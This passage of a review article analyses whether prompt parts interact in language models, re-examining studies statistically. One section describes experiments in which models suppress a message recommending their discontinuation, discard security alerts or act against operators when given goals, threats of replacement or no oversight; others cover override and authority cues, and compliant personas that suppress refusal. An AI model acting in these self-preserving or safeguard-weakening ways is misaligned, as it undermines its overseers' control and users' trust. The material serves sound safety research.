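Position and number also matter together. When the system prompt already had a copy, adding a second after the question raised the rate by 5.7 points, even though a single copy after the question did no better than a single copy elsewhere. Some of this gain is of little use to a reader. In a blinded check of 30 responses that the software scored as improved, the author saw no difference in 20. The share of correct answers was 60.21% with either one copy or two, and the share of responses that committed to an answer too early rose from 1.5%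 to 2.3% with the second copy.

Lavrenko also controlled for length, because a second copy made the text before the provisional answer 7.5% longer. The share of the question's vocabulary that the model restated before answering rose by 1.4 points with two copies, but by 0.4 points among responses of similar length, with an interval that just included zero. When the extra copy came after the question, controlling for length reduced the gain from 2.2 points to 1.2. This adjustment may remove some of the real effect, since the second copy causes the longer text.

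### How often interactions are large

A factorial experiment can establish whether the effects of specific wordings depend on one another, but only for the questions, order and measurement scale it used, and it does not establish why. These studies chose which prompt parts to vary for different reasons, and there are too few of them to estimate how often such dependence occurs in general, but they allow some rough comparisons.

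In Liu's 32 scores, the average interactions between pairs of blocks range from −0.019 to +0.031, against an average effect of 0.162 for tool use. Averages over all combinations can hide a strong interaction that appears in only a few of them, as with Llama 3 and the persona. Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether accounting for pairwise interactions helps in choosing a prompt. For 27 combinations of model, data and type of example, they chose a prompt once by adding up the techniques' Shapley values and once by including the interactions between pairs. Including the interactions led to a better prompt in 11 cases, a worse one in 6 and an equally good one in 10. Six of the 11 improvements were on StereoSet, where including the interactions never led to a worse prompt. The other two collections accounted for the remaining 5 improvements and all 6 of the worse results.

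The share of variance that an additive model explains is a poor guide to whether a finished prompt's score depends on its combination of parts. Suppose that one of five parts always adds 0.16 to the score, and that another 0.10 is added only when all five parts are present. Because the second effect occurs in only one of the 32 combinations, an additive model would still explain 96% of the variance, but it would underestimate the complete prompt's score by about 0.08.

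## Experiments on goals, roles and safety instructions

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured how well models answer questions. Safety researchers vary prompts in a similar way to find out what leads a model to act against people's wishes, and which instructions prevent it. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran 23 models a total of 628,653 times in 11 simulated workplaces. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning an action of its own that violates a norm or people's intentions. For example, an assistant that selects important messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant, and a spam filter could discard a security alert.

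The researchers varied 12 factors independently. Six were about the model's strategic situation: whether the system prompt stated a goal, whether people in the scenario had a conflicting goal, whether the model faced a threat such as replacement, whether anyone would review its actions, whether the unsanctioned action would work, and whether its reasoning was private. The other six were instructions against misaligned action, instructions on independence, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

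### An equation without interactions

The main analysis fits a logistic regression:

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline with a separate value for each pair of model and environment. Each F is the setting of one factor, and c(F) is the amount, positive or negative, that it adds to the log-odds. If the right-hand side is x, the probability of the behaviour is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each c(F) depends on only one factor, so the equation assumes that a safety instruction shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever goal, threat or other instruction accompanies it.

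An instruction that halves the odds of a behaviour lowers its rate from 50% to 33%, but from 2% to only 1%. The floor effect described earlier can therefore make a safety instruction look almost useless in a prompt that rarely produces the behaviour.

Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned action and instructions on independence had the largest effects. The instructions against misaligned action ranged from a request to avoid anything the user would not want, to a list of forbidden behaviours such as deception and sabotage. The most permissive instruction on independence included the phrase "You Can Just Do Things", and the strictest told the model to defer to humans. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a significant effect in a single model and environment, it raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Reversals were therefore rare, but the size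 of an effect can still vary greatly.

The effect of a goal depends on the environment it appears in, or at least on how that environment defines bad behaviour. In one environment, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as unsanctioned. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this one of four environments in which the behaviour may not go against human intentions. Excluding all four greatly reduced the effects of stated goals and goal conflicts in the more capable half of the models, but changed most other effects little. The main equation cannot show this dependence, because it gives each factor a single effect across all environments.

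### Goals and conflicts over them

A stated goal and a goal conflict could plausibly interact, because a company's change of strategy conflicts with a model's goal only if the model has that goal. The equation, however, adds one fixed amount for the goal and another for the conflict. In one transcript from the chip scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided not to send the email straight away, citing both its instruction to put business results ahead of abstract principles and a colleague's message about what a change of supplier would cost. Either passage alone would have given it less reason to hesitate. The researchers chose this transcript because it was unusually long, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

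The only interactions they tested involved a different factor, whether the unsanctioned action would work. They checked whether this mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody was reviewing its actions, or when it had particular reasoning instructions, but they found nothing significant and give no estimates. They did not look further because interactions are harder to estimate, would often average out across models and environments, and are probably smaller than the main effects. But the second reason is an argument for estimating interactions separately in each environment.

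The transcripts and code are public, so other researchers could do this. Nine environments vary both goal factors, and the published sampling shares imply roughly these numbers of runs:

| | No stated goal | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 14,700 | 119,100 |
| Goal conflict | 44,200 | 357,400 |

The smallest cell averages only about 70 runs per model-environment pair. Sonnet 4.5 in the chip scenario, for example, should have 69, and if none of them showed the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. The interaction could be estimated more precisely in one of the corporate email environments, where unsanctioned behaviour occurred in 33% of 86,496 runs. About 2,400 of those runs should have neither a goal nor a conflict. If all four rates were near a third, the pooled runs would be enough to estimate the interaction to within about 2 percentage points. Testing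 whether safety instructions work less well under a goal conflict would be harder, because each of the three wordings against unwanted or misaligned action appears in only 5% of runs.

The researchers also estimated how much predictable variation the additive equation misses. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran selected prompts 30 times each and calculated how well the best possible formula could predict the behaviour. An additive equation with extra terms for the details of each environment captured about half of the predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less. Interactions could account for some of the rest, as could details that neither version includes. The researchers suspect that the random choice of documents had a large effect in one scenario.

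### Circular analysis

Early versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. This risks what they call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which the model faces shutdown, rewrites it until the model misbehaves, and then deletes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the model has no particular concern for its own survival, because the researcher chose wording that produced misbehaviour with the threat in place.

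Chance alone can produce such a fall. If a researcher runs 20 rewrites 20 times each, and all have a true rate of 5%, there is a 79% chance that the best of them shows the behaviour at least three times, an apparent rate of 15% or more. Fresh runs of the chosen version would expose this kind of luck. If the chosen wording really does work only together with the threat, fresh runs would confirm the interaction, but it may be peculiar to that wording and reveal little about how the model responds to threats in general. Batorski and colleagues' search for spurious prompts had the same problem, because it chose complete prompts that scored well.

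To reduce the risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and aimed for revisions that raised the average rate. This only partly reduces the risk, because some combinations were more common than others. A goal was present in 89% of runs and a conflict in 75%, so two thirds of runs had both. A revision that worked only with both could still have raised the average. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the rates for rarer settings downwards, but do not consider it a major limitation. It could also make a goal and a conflict appear to reinforce each other, so anyone who finds that interaction in the public data should check it in newly written scenarios.

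It is also unclear how far the results apply to ordinary use. The researchers optimised the environments to produce the behaviour, and some models detected that the situation was artificial. The researchers found at least some stated suspicion of this in 30% of the Claude Opus 4.5 transcripts they checked.

### A stated objective and a user's tone

In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated interactions between the objective in a system prompt and the tone of the user's message. The system prompt put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any combination of four kinds of pressure: commands, insults, approval that depended on the answer, and insistence that the model accept the user's version of reality. The researchers tested the resulting 32 prompts on six models with about 30,000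 multiple-choice questions. To measure deference, they had the user suggest a wrong answer and recorded whether the model accepted it.

Their regression has an interaction term for the objective with each kind of pressure, but none for pairs of pressures. It codes every factor as −1 or +1, so the effect of adding a kind of pressure is twice the sum of its own coefficient and the interaction under the pleasing objective, and twice the difference under the accuracy objective. For insistence in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the coefficients are 0.103 and −0.537. Under the accuracy objective, insistence therefore adds 2 × (0.103 + 0.537) = 1.28 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of accepting the wrong answer by 3.6. The same calculation gives these multipliers for all six models:

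| Model | Accuracy objective | Pleasing objective | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 0.42 | p < 0.001 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1 | 0.53 | p < 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | 184 | 64 | not significant |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 3.8 | not significant |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.6 | 4.5 | not significant |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 3.7 | not significant |

The first two models show the reversed pattern. An and colleagues describe Gemini's result as suppression, in which the objective weakens the effect of the pressure. The coefficients imply that the objective reversed the effect, because insistence more than halved the odds that Gemini would accept the wrong answer under the pleasing objective. A ceiling effect cannot explain this drop, since it could only hide a rise. An and colleagues suggest that some objectives trigger an implicit form of moderation against manipulation. This is possible, but the experiment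 cannot confirm it because it recorded only answers.

The paper reports significance levels without confidence intervals. For Gemini, the two effects differ by 2.1 in log-odds, and p < 0.001 implies a 95% interval no wider than 0.9 to 3.4. The interaction is therefore clear, but its size is uncertain, and the paper does not separately test the fall under the pleasing objective. For GPT-5, the interaction is not significant, but the two multipliers differ almost threefold, so the result may reflect imprecise estimates rather than additive effects.

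An and colleagues call the three smaller Qwen models close to additive in log-odds. This fits the results for deference but not those for accuracy. In Qwen3-14B, insistence cut the odds of a correct answer by 27% under the accuracy objective and by 80% under the pleasing objective (interaction p < 0.001). Whether two prompt parts look additive can therefore depend on which behaviour the researcher scores.

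### Ethical principles in three kinds of team

The framework around an instruction can also include other models. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) put five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different personas into a team. The team had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator whose edits reached the others as policy updates, or no leader. In half the runs, a long set of ethical principles and self-checks came before each agent's role. The agents then discussed how to respond to an automated building manager that made increasingly coercive demands. Each of the six combinations of leadership type and presence or absence of the ethical principles had 25 runs.

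Fukui scored the discussions on four indices, built mainly from keyword counts and the share of private remarks. The interaction between principles and team structure was not significant for three of them, with p-values from 0.15 to 0.56. The paper's hypothesis summary lists one of these interactions as supported, but the statistic it gives is for the main effect of team structure.

The exception (p = 0.002) was an index of "collective pathology", which rises with private remarks and sexual words and falls with protective words. In teams with a hidden coordinator, the principles lowered this index from 1.94 to 1.08. Their average effect across all teams was close to zero, so they must have raised the index by about 0.4 on average in the other two structures. The two effects therefore differ by about 1.3. Fukui gives no interval for this difference, but the published test implies a margin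 of error of at least 0.7.

Fukui interprets the result as "pathway switching", in which the principles turn a visible group problem into private withdrawal. A simpler explanation is that the principles' ban on sexually explicit content suppresses more sexual words in teams that use more of them. The building manager demands sexual disclosures, and the index counts sexual words. Fukui considers a similar objection and reports further analyses, but they concern the effect of team structure and do not retest the interaction.

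The principles also reduced signs of deliberation by 1.0 standard deviations and references to other agents by 1.3. Fukui concludes that the reductions were uniform across team structures. But with 25 runs per combination, the margin of error on the difference between two structures is about 0.8 standard deviations, so reductions of 0.6 in one and 1.4 in another would be compatible with the data. A second task, in which teams reviewed a software specification, could not show an effect because all 125 teams found at least one of the three planted errors.

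### Emotional appeals and rules against them

A null result needs the same check for room. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, asked eight models to decide loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priorities according to explicit rules. Each case came with either an emotional story or a neutral passage of similar length, and the outcome was the difference in approval rates between the two. In one experiment, they crossed two possible safeguards, a rule that personal stories are inadmissible and the placement of the story in a separate block. The emotional story changed approvals by these amounts, in percentage points:

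| | Story in a separate block | Story among the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule present | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Rule removed | −0.3 | +2.4 |

The interaction is 2.4 − 1.1 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.8 points, and Chun and Elkins conclude there is no synergy. They don't report an interval for the interaction, but the intervals for the four cells imply a margin of about 7 points, so it could lie between −6 and +8. That range is much wider than the ±3 points they treat as practically zero.

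An emotional story could make approval more likely in every case and still barely raise the average approval rate, even though that rate was 34% in a related experiment with the same cases. The rules call for approval or priority treatment in three of the nine cases and refusal or waiting in the other six. If models usually follow the rules, the average combines three rates near 100% with six near 0%. If those rates were 99% and 1%, and an emotional story doubled the odds of approval in every case, the average would rise by only 0.8 points, which this experiment could not have detected.

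The decisions could be changed by an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, which raised approvals from 33.8% to 84.8%, although its effect ranged from almost nothing in Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 70 points in Mistral-7B. The study is therefore good evidence that emotional stories rarely change clear-cut decisions. It is much weaker evidence on whether the two safeguards depend on each other, because the story had no clear effect even with both removed, so there was little for them to prevent.

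Borderline cases would be a better test. Chun and Elkins tested three, but did not vary the safeguards in them. In the academic case, the story raised approvals by an estimated 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 17.9.

### Personas

Spliethöver and colleagues found that a persona could be harmless in one prompt and harmful in another. Most persona studies change only the persona and the model, so they can show that a persona's effect varies between models but not that it varies with the rest of the prompt.

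*The Alignment Floor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two models accepted a user's false claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 15% of runs without a persona and in 15% to 20% with each of six personas. Amazon's Nova Lite accepted it in 30% of runs without a persona, 50% with an outgoing one and 5% with a sceptical one. The researchers conclude that Claude has an "alignment floor", which makes it safe to customise, and that Nova does not.

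These comparisons are weak because each condition had only 20 runs. The p-values reported for Nova's outgoing and sceptical personas, 0.17 and 0.046, are one-sided. The usual two-sided values are about 0.33 and 0.09. The paper also proposes that a model has a floor if its rates under different personas differ by less than 10 percentage points. But if a model had a constant rate of 15%, the highest and lowest of seven independent samples of 20 runs would typically differ by about 20 points. Claude's much smaller spread suggests that the same few questions misled it each time. If so, the result is more informative about those 20 questions than about false claims in general.

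Zhang and colleagues propose placing a sceptical persona underneath the one that a user chooses. They expect the sceptical layer to dominate, which would keep the rate of accepting false claims near 5%, but they did not test the combination. If the personas' effects add in percentage points, Nova's separate rates imply that a sceptical and outgoing persona would accept 5 + 50 − 30 = 25% of false claims. If the effects add in log-odds, the prediction is 11%. Testing both personas together would be straightforward, but 20 runs could not reliably distinguish these predictions. We also could not tell from the rate how the model represents the two personas internally.

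The effect of a persona can also depend on details that should not matter. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas raised scores or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered some scores by almost 30 points. This measure uses the worst result from a group of irrelevant personas, so noise alone pushes it below zero, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large drop on hundreds of questions.

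The researchers then added requirements meant to make the persona affect performance only in the intended ways. These improved robustness only in the largest, most capable models, plausibly because smaller models can adopt a persona but cannot reliably follow instructions that limit its effects. Evidence that the requirements interact with the persona would have to show that they help more with a persona than without one.

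### Cues that decide between two instructions

Some phrases in a prompt ask for nothing themselves and can work only through an instruction beside them. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, gave five open models two instructions that could not both be followed, such as to summarise the benefits of renewable energy in bullet points and to do so in a single paragraph. Before the second instruction they placed one of 400 short cues, such as "Make this the sole focus right now". They used 50 pairs of instructions and tested each pair in both orders. Averaged over the models, the responses were:

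| Text before the second instruction | Followed only the second | Followed only the first | Attempted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 9.0% | 87.2% |
| Nonsense of similar length | 26.3% | 30.3% | 42.3% |
| Cue | 46.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% |

Cues produced a gain of 43 points for the second instruction compared with no text, but nonsense produced about half of that gain. Nonsense mainly stopped the models from attempting both instructions. Among responses that followed only one instruction, the share that followed the second was 30% with no text, 46% with nonsense and 67% with a cue. Almost any interruption therefore seems to make models more likely to choose one instruction, and the cue's meaning then favours the instruction after it.

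The averages don't show some differences between models. Given nonsense cues, Mistral-7B followed only the first instruction in 58% of cases, and the Qwen models sometimes copied the nonsense into their answers as a label. Still, meaningful cues worked better than nonsense in every model.

A cue's effect also depends on its position. In a preliminary test, cues placed before the first instruction had little effect, and the models still attempted both instructions more than 60% of the time. Differences in strength between cues were also about nine times smaller there than before the second instruction. Geng and colleagues placed cues before the second instruction in the main experiment because this made the differences easier to measure. They acknowledge that their results combine the effect of a cue with the advantage of coming last.

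This limits how far the ranking of cues applies. Claims of authority and direct overrides were the most effective group, with 55% of responses following only the second instruction, and fictional or hypothetical framing was the least effective, with 38%. The ranking of the 13 more specific cue types was similar across the four larger models, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. But every cue in that comparison came before the last instruction in a short prompt. The main experiment did not test cues near the start of a long system prompt, where a developer might put "this is the top priority" in front of a rule, and the preliminary results suggest that such a cue may have much less effect there.

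## Measurements inside the model

Rates of behaviour can show that the effect of one part of a prompt depends on another part, but not where in the model the two combine. With an open model, researchers can record the numbers it computes while reading a prompt and check whether the change two parts make together equals the sum of the changes each makes alone.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for every token in the text. The list starts as a code for that token alone and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer does this:

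new state = old state + information from other tokens + the layer's own computation on the result

Each layer uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. It gives each earlier token a weight, transforms that token's state, and adds the weighted sum of the transformed states to the current token's state. Because the weights depend on the states, a sentence early in a prompt can change what information later tokens receive from the rest of the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for every possible next token. The prompt tokens' states stay in memory while the model writes, so it can attend to the prompt again at each new token.

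A researcher can measure a sentence's effect by running the model with and without it and subtracting one state from the other. The difference is also a vector, with a length (how much changed) and a direction (what changed). The cosine of the angle between two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a vector to the residual stream while it runs. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), steering can influence behaviours such as refusal, flattery and the choice of language.

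### A persona and a task as vectors

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, used this method on prompts that combine a persona with a task. Each test compared four prompts:

| | Baseline task | Task under study |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline persona** | As a thoughtful person, give advice on a difficult decision | As a thoughtful person, recommend a book |
| **Persona under study** | As Warren Buffett, give advice on a difficult decision | As Warren Buffett, recommend a book |

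Subtracting the top-left state from each of the other three gives the persona vector (bottom-left), the task vector (top-right) and the joint vector (bottom-right). The interaction is the joint vector minus the persona and task vectors. This is the earlier formula for rates applied to vectors, except that the baseline is a neutral persona and task instead of no text.

Xu then tested whether the interaction affects the output. While the model processed the full prompt, Xu replaced its state at one layer and one token with the additive prediction (the baseline state plus the persona and task vectors) and let the model continue. Xu compared the probabilities for ten tokens of the answer with those from a run without the replacement, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. Xu treats a divergence below about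 0.1 as essentially no change in the output.

The short set of prompts had 12 combinations of famous personas and tasks, and the long set had 48 combinations with personas a sentence long. These are the median divergences for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model:

| Layer | Short set, last prompt token | Short set, first answer token | Long set, last prompt token | Long set, first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
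| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.229 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 1.371 | – | 0.518 | 0.157 |

The additive prediction works well in early layers but gets worse in later ones. It holds through more layers at the first answer token than at the last prompt token. Two small Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Xu concludes that personas and tasks combine almost additively in a limited region near the start of the answer.

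The low divergence in early layers is weak evidence for additivity, because there may be little to combine there yet. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how far a change of prompt moved the state at the last prompt token in six models. The relative change was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and grew almost steadily with depth, to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. If two prompts produce nearly the same state, almost any mixture of the two states can replace either one. The full text also remains in the prompt, so later layers can use the persona text again to correct an error. A useful control would insert the state from the prompt with the baseline persona. If the divergence were just as low, we could infer nothing about additivity from the original result. Xu does not report the divergence for this control.

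The directions of the vectors are also less conclusive than they look. At layer 14 in the long set, the median cosine between the joint vector and the sum of the separate vectors was 0.818 at the last prompt token. Xu checked that the persona and task vectors were not simply parallel, and their cosine was 0.171. But if the persona had no influence in the full prompt, the joint vector would equal the task vector, and its cosine with the sum would still be 0.77 if the persona and task vectors were equally long, or 0.91 if the task vector were twice as long. A cosine of 0.818 also implies that the interaction is more than half as long as the joint vector. Xu acknowledges that the interaction can be large and suggests that the rescaling step before the next layer may absorb some of it, but did not test this.

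### The marker test

Xu also checked whether the altered model still wrote like the persona. For each of the eight long personas, Xu listed words the persona might use, such as "redundancy" for an engineer, and looked for them in the first 80 tokens of answers to three review tasks.

| Condition | Answers with at least one marker | Mean number of different markers |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, untouched | 16 of 24 | 1.21 |
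| Full prompt, additive prediction inserted | 14 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Full prompt, persona vector subtracted | 15 of 24 | 0.96 |
| Task alone, no persona text | 1 of 24 | 0.08 |

The third row undermines Xu's reading of the second as confirmation that the additive prediction preserves the persona, because subtracting the persona vector preserved it just as well. As long as the persona text is in the prompt, the model can attend to it at every later token, so changing one state at layer 14 has little effect. The test gives the same result whether the persona's contribution is present or missing, so it cannot show that the contribution was correct. Xu also explains the third row by attention, but does not withdraw the claim about the second.

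The word lists are also loose. "Understand" and "for example" count as signs of a teacher, and "evidence" counts for both the journalist and the lawyer. The low score without a persona suggests that such words did not often appear by chance, but the 24 scores in that row come from only three texts, each checked against eight lists. Xu's software always picked the most likely token, so the task alone produced the same answer for every persona.

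### Replacing the persona text with a vector

In a more demanding test, Xu gave Gemma the task with the baseline persona in place of the original persona text, then inserted the stored additive prediction at the last prompt token. This is equivalent to adding the persona vector to the state already there. The goal was to reproduce Gemma's answer to the full prompt.

| What Xu inserted | Median divergence from the full prompt |
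|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.05 |
| Additive prediction at layer 14 | 2.84 |
| Additive prediction at three layers | 2.81 |
| Additive prediction at nine layers | 3.01 |
| The full prompt's own state at layer 14 | 2.64 |

The stored vector closed about 7% of the gap. Even the correct state, which includes any interaction, closed only 13% (last row), so the missing interaction was not the main problem. Most of the persona's effect on the answer came by some other route, presumably through the states of the persona text and of the task text after it.

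*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) expresses this limit as an equation. The difference between two runs is the sum of the change from replacing one token's state while everything else stays fixed, and the change from replacing everything else while that state stays fixed. The second part need not be small. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that prompts change the model's state strongly at some tokens of the answer and barely at others, another reason one stored vector is a poor substitute for text.

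Other tasks are easier to compress. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to combine the states of an instruction's tokens into one vector, which they inserted at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B in place of the instruction. The instructions asked for short facts, such as a country's capital. Accuracy was 85.4% with the vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither. On three kinds of task absent from the network's training, accuracy was 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the instruction. Xu's vector came from simple subtraction, entered the model later and had to sustain a persona over many words, so any of these differences could explain its failure.

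### From one state to the whole effect

Even a perfect additive result at one layer and token would not rule out interactions elsewhere. In "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book", the persona comes first, so the states of the words "recommend a book" contain information about it. Those states may combine persona and task in ways that never appear at the last prompt token, and the model can use them directly when it generates the answer. Later layers can also combine the contributions of persona and task non-additively, because their attention weights and other computations are not simple sums.

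Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured a related effect, how an instruction's influence depends on the content it applies to. They gave models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and looked for a rule that turns the internal states under the first prompt into those under the second. The simplest rule adds the same vector to every state, so the instruction has the same internal effect on all content. This explained the largest share of the change, but adding a constant cannot move sad stories closer together or further from happy ones. Only rules that also mix the dimensions of the state came close to reproducing how the content was arranged under the second prompt, and they improved the answers further. An instruction's effect can therefore depend on the content in ways that matter for the answer, even when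 most of the change is a constant shift.

Effects can also fail to add up within a single instruction. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took the states at the last token of an instruction and inserted them into a prompt that contained only the question. In small OLMo-2 models, inserting the states from two layers together improved the correct answer's rank by more than the sum of the separate improvements. This is partly because they measured rank as one divided by the rank, so moving an answer from 100th to 10th place adds 0.09, while moving it from 10th to first adds 0.9. But they found the same pattern in the answer's raw score, which avoids this problem. They warn that testing one component at a time can undervalue a component that works only with another. Deleting sentences from a prompt one at a time can undervalue sentences in the same way.

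In other cases, the effects of internal components combine with little interaction. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports switching off three groups of attention heads in every combination. Adding all the interaction terms raised the share of variance explained only from 57.2% to 57.8%. Whether internal effects add up evidently depends on which components and which behaviour are examined.

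### Additivity in the probabilities

Researchers can also test whether effects add up by using the probabilities a model assigns, without examining its internal states. Oyama and colleagues represent each model as a vector of the log-probabilities it assigns to the responses in thousands of fixed prompt-response pairs. Changing the prompts shifts this vector. As described earlier, the shift from both repeating the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning was roughly the sum of the shifts from each change alone.

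This scale favours additivity because whole responses are very improbable, and for small probabilities the logarithm is almost the same as the log-odds, so the upper limit on probability has little effect. Oyama and colleagues also point out that additivity follows if the changes are small enough for a linear approximation.

Scores on five standard tests showed a similar pattern. Across 485 models, the sum of the score changes from each edit alone correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the change from both edits together. However, every change is measured from the same original score, so a model that scored low by chance in the original run will seem to gain in every condition. This shared error raises the correlation even if the true effects are not additive. The vectors predicted the models' scores better than they predicted changes in those scores. For the combined edit, predicted and actual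 changes correlated at only 0.50 to 0.72.

Qin and colleagues found a much less orderly picture in their study of 50 models. They masked words to measure joint effects, which they calculated as dividends in log-odds. The dividends sum to the model's score by definition, so it is more informative that the largest 3% to 5% of them were enough to reproduce the score closely.

Their sensitivity metric compares each large dividend under two versions of the prompt template:

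|I₁ − I₂| / ½(|I₁| + |I₂|)

It then averages the results. In one example, changing the template moved the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.62 to 0.61, which gives 0.03. The same change moved the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, which gives 2, the maximum. Averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. If every joint effect kept its sign, an average of 1.27 would correspond to a change by a factor of about 4.5.

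The metric exaggerates some changes because any reversal of sign scores 2, even if the dividend on one side is very small. Still, the result is relevant because the template is part of the framework, and averages over many responses, like those in Oyama and colleagues' work, can hide this kind of dependence. However, the measurements come from outputs on masked text, so they describe the model's behaviour on unusual inputs, not its internal states.

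### Refusal and persona

Some of the clearest internal evidence of dependence concerns safety behaviour. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied the internal representations of refusal and of personas in two open chat models. When a representation of a compliant persona was active, the models refused much less, and one almost stopped refusing. Further tests indicated that the persona affects whether a refusal reaches the output after the model has computed it, rather than simply adding a push against refusal. Researchers who study only the refusal representation would miss this effect.

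Zhong and Li changed the representations directly, so their results do not show how often a persona written in a system prompt would have the same effect. The behavioural persona studies in the previous section do not show this either, because they did not measure refusal.

Whether a persona changes the effect of steering a model with an internal vector can also depend on the behaviour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a vector that tracks which tasks a model's default assistant character prefers. Steering with it moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95% on average, and the effect was similarly large under all six personas tested. In open-ended writing, though, the same vector seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

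### Additive evidence and abrupt behaviour

As the threshold example in the first section showed, two prompt parts can produce a behaviour together without altering each other's effects. The same can happen in log-odds without a fixed cut-off. Suppose a behaviour's log-odds start at −6 and each of two parts adds 4:

| | Neither | First part | Second part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −6 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
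| Rate | 0.2% | 12% | 12% | 88% |

Each part contributes exactly 4 with or without the other. The result still looks like strong synergy, because adding percentage points would predict 24% with both. By the lower limit given earlier, at least 64% of cases need both parts.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested an account of this kind. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would make certain statements, after up to 128 examples answered in the manner of a persona, such as a narcissist. They also steered the model towards or away from the persona. Their equation for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is:

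log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The constants a and γ set the size of the two effects, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The researchers interpret the examples as evidence for the persona, and steering as a change in how plausible the persona was to begin with. As examples are added, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat at first, rises steeply around 50% and levels off. Steering moves the curve sideways, so the model needs fewer or more examples to reach the same probability.

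In Llama-3.1-8B, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities at steering strengths not used to fit it. It also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answer to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar in two other small models and a 70-billion-parameter one. The equation failed when steering was very strong, and the probabilities then moved towards 50%.

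This is good evidence that abrupt changes can come from additive contributions, but it is indirect for instructions, which the experiment did not vary. Bigelow and colleagues also did not fit an interaction between steering and examples. A correlation of 0.98 does not show that the interaction is zero, because two S-shaped curves that run from near 0% to near 100% can correlate very highly even if their slopes differ somewhat. They also fitted averages over many questions, and an earlier section showed that averaging can distort additivity in log-odds.

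### Telling the two accounts apart

On the threshold account, an instruction always contributes the same amount, and the framework only determines whether that amount is enough. The alternative is that the framework changes the contribution itself. These observations would help to separate them:

| Observation | Threshold account | Changed contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds that the instruction adds, with and without the framework | Same | Different |
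| Log-odds as the framework grows stronger in steps, with and without the instruction | Parallel lines | Lines that spread, converge or cross |
| Effect within an unrelated framework that produces the same starting rate | Same | Probably smaller |
| Effect of inserting the instruction's internal changes, recorded without the framework, into a run with it | Full effect | Partial or no effect |

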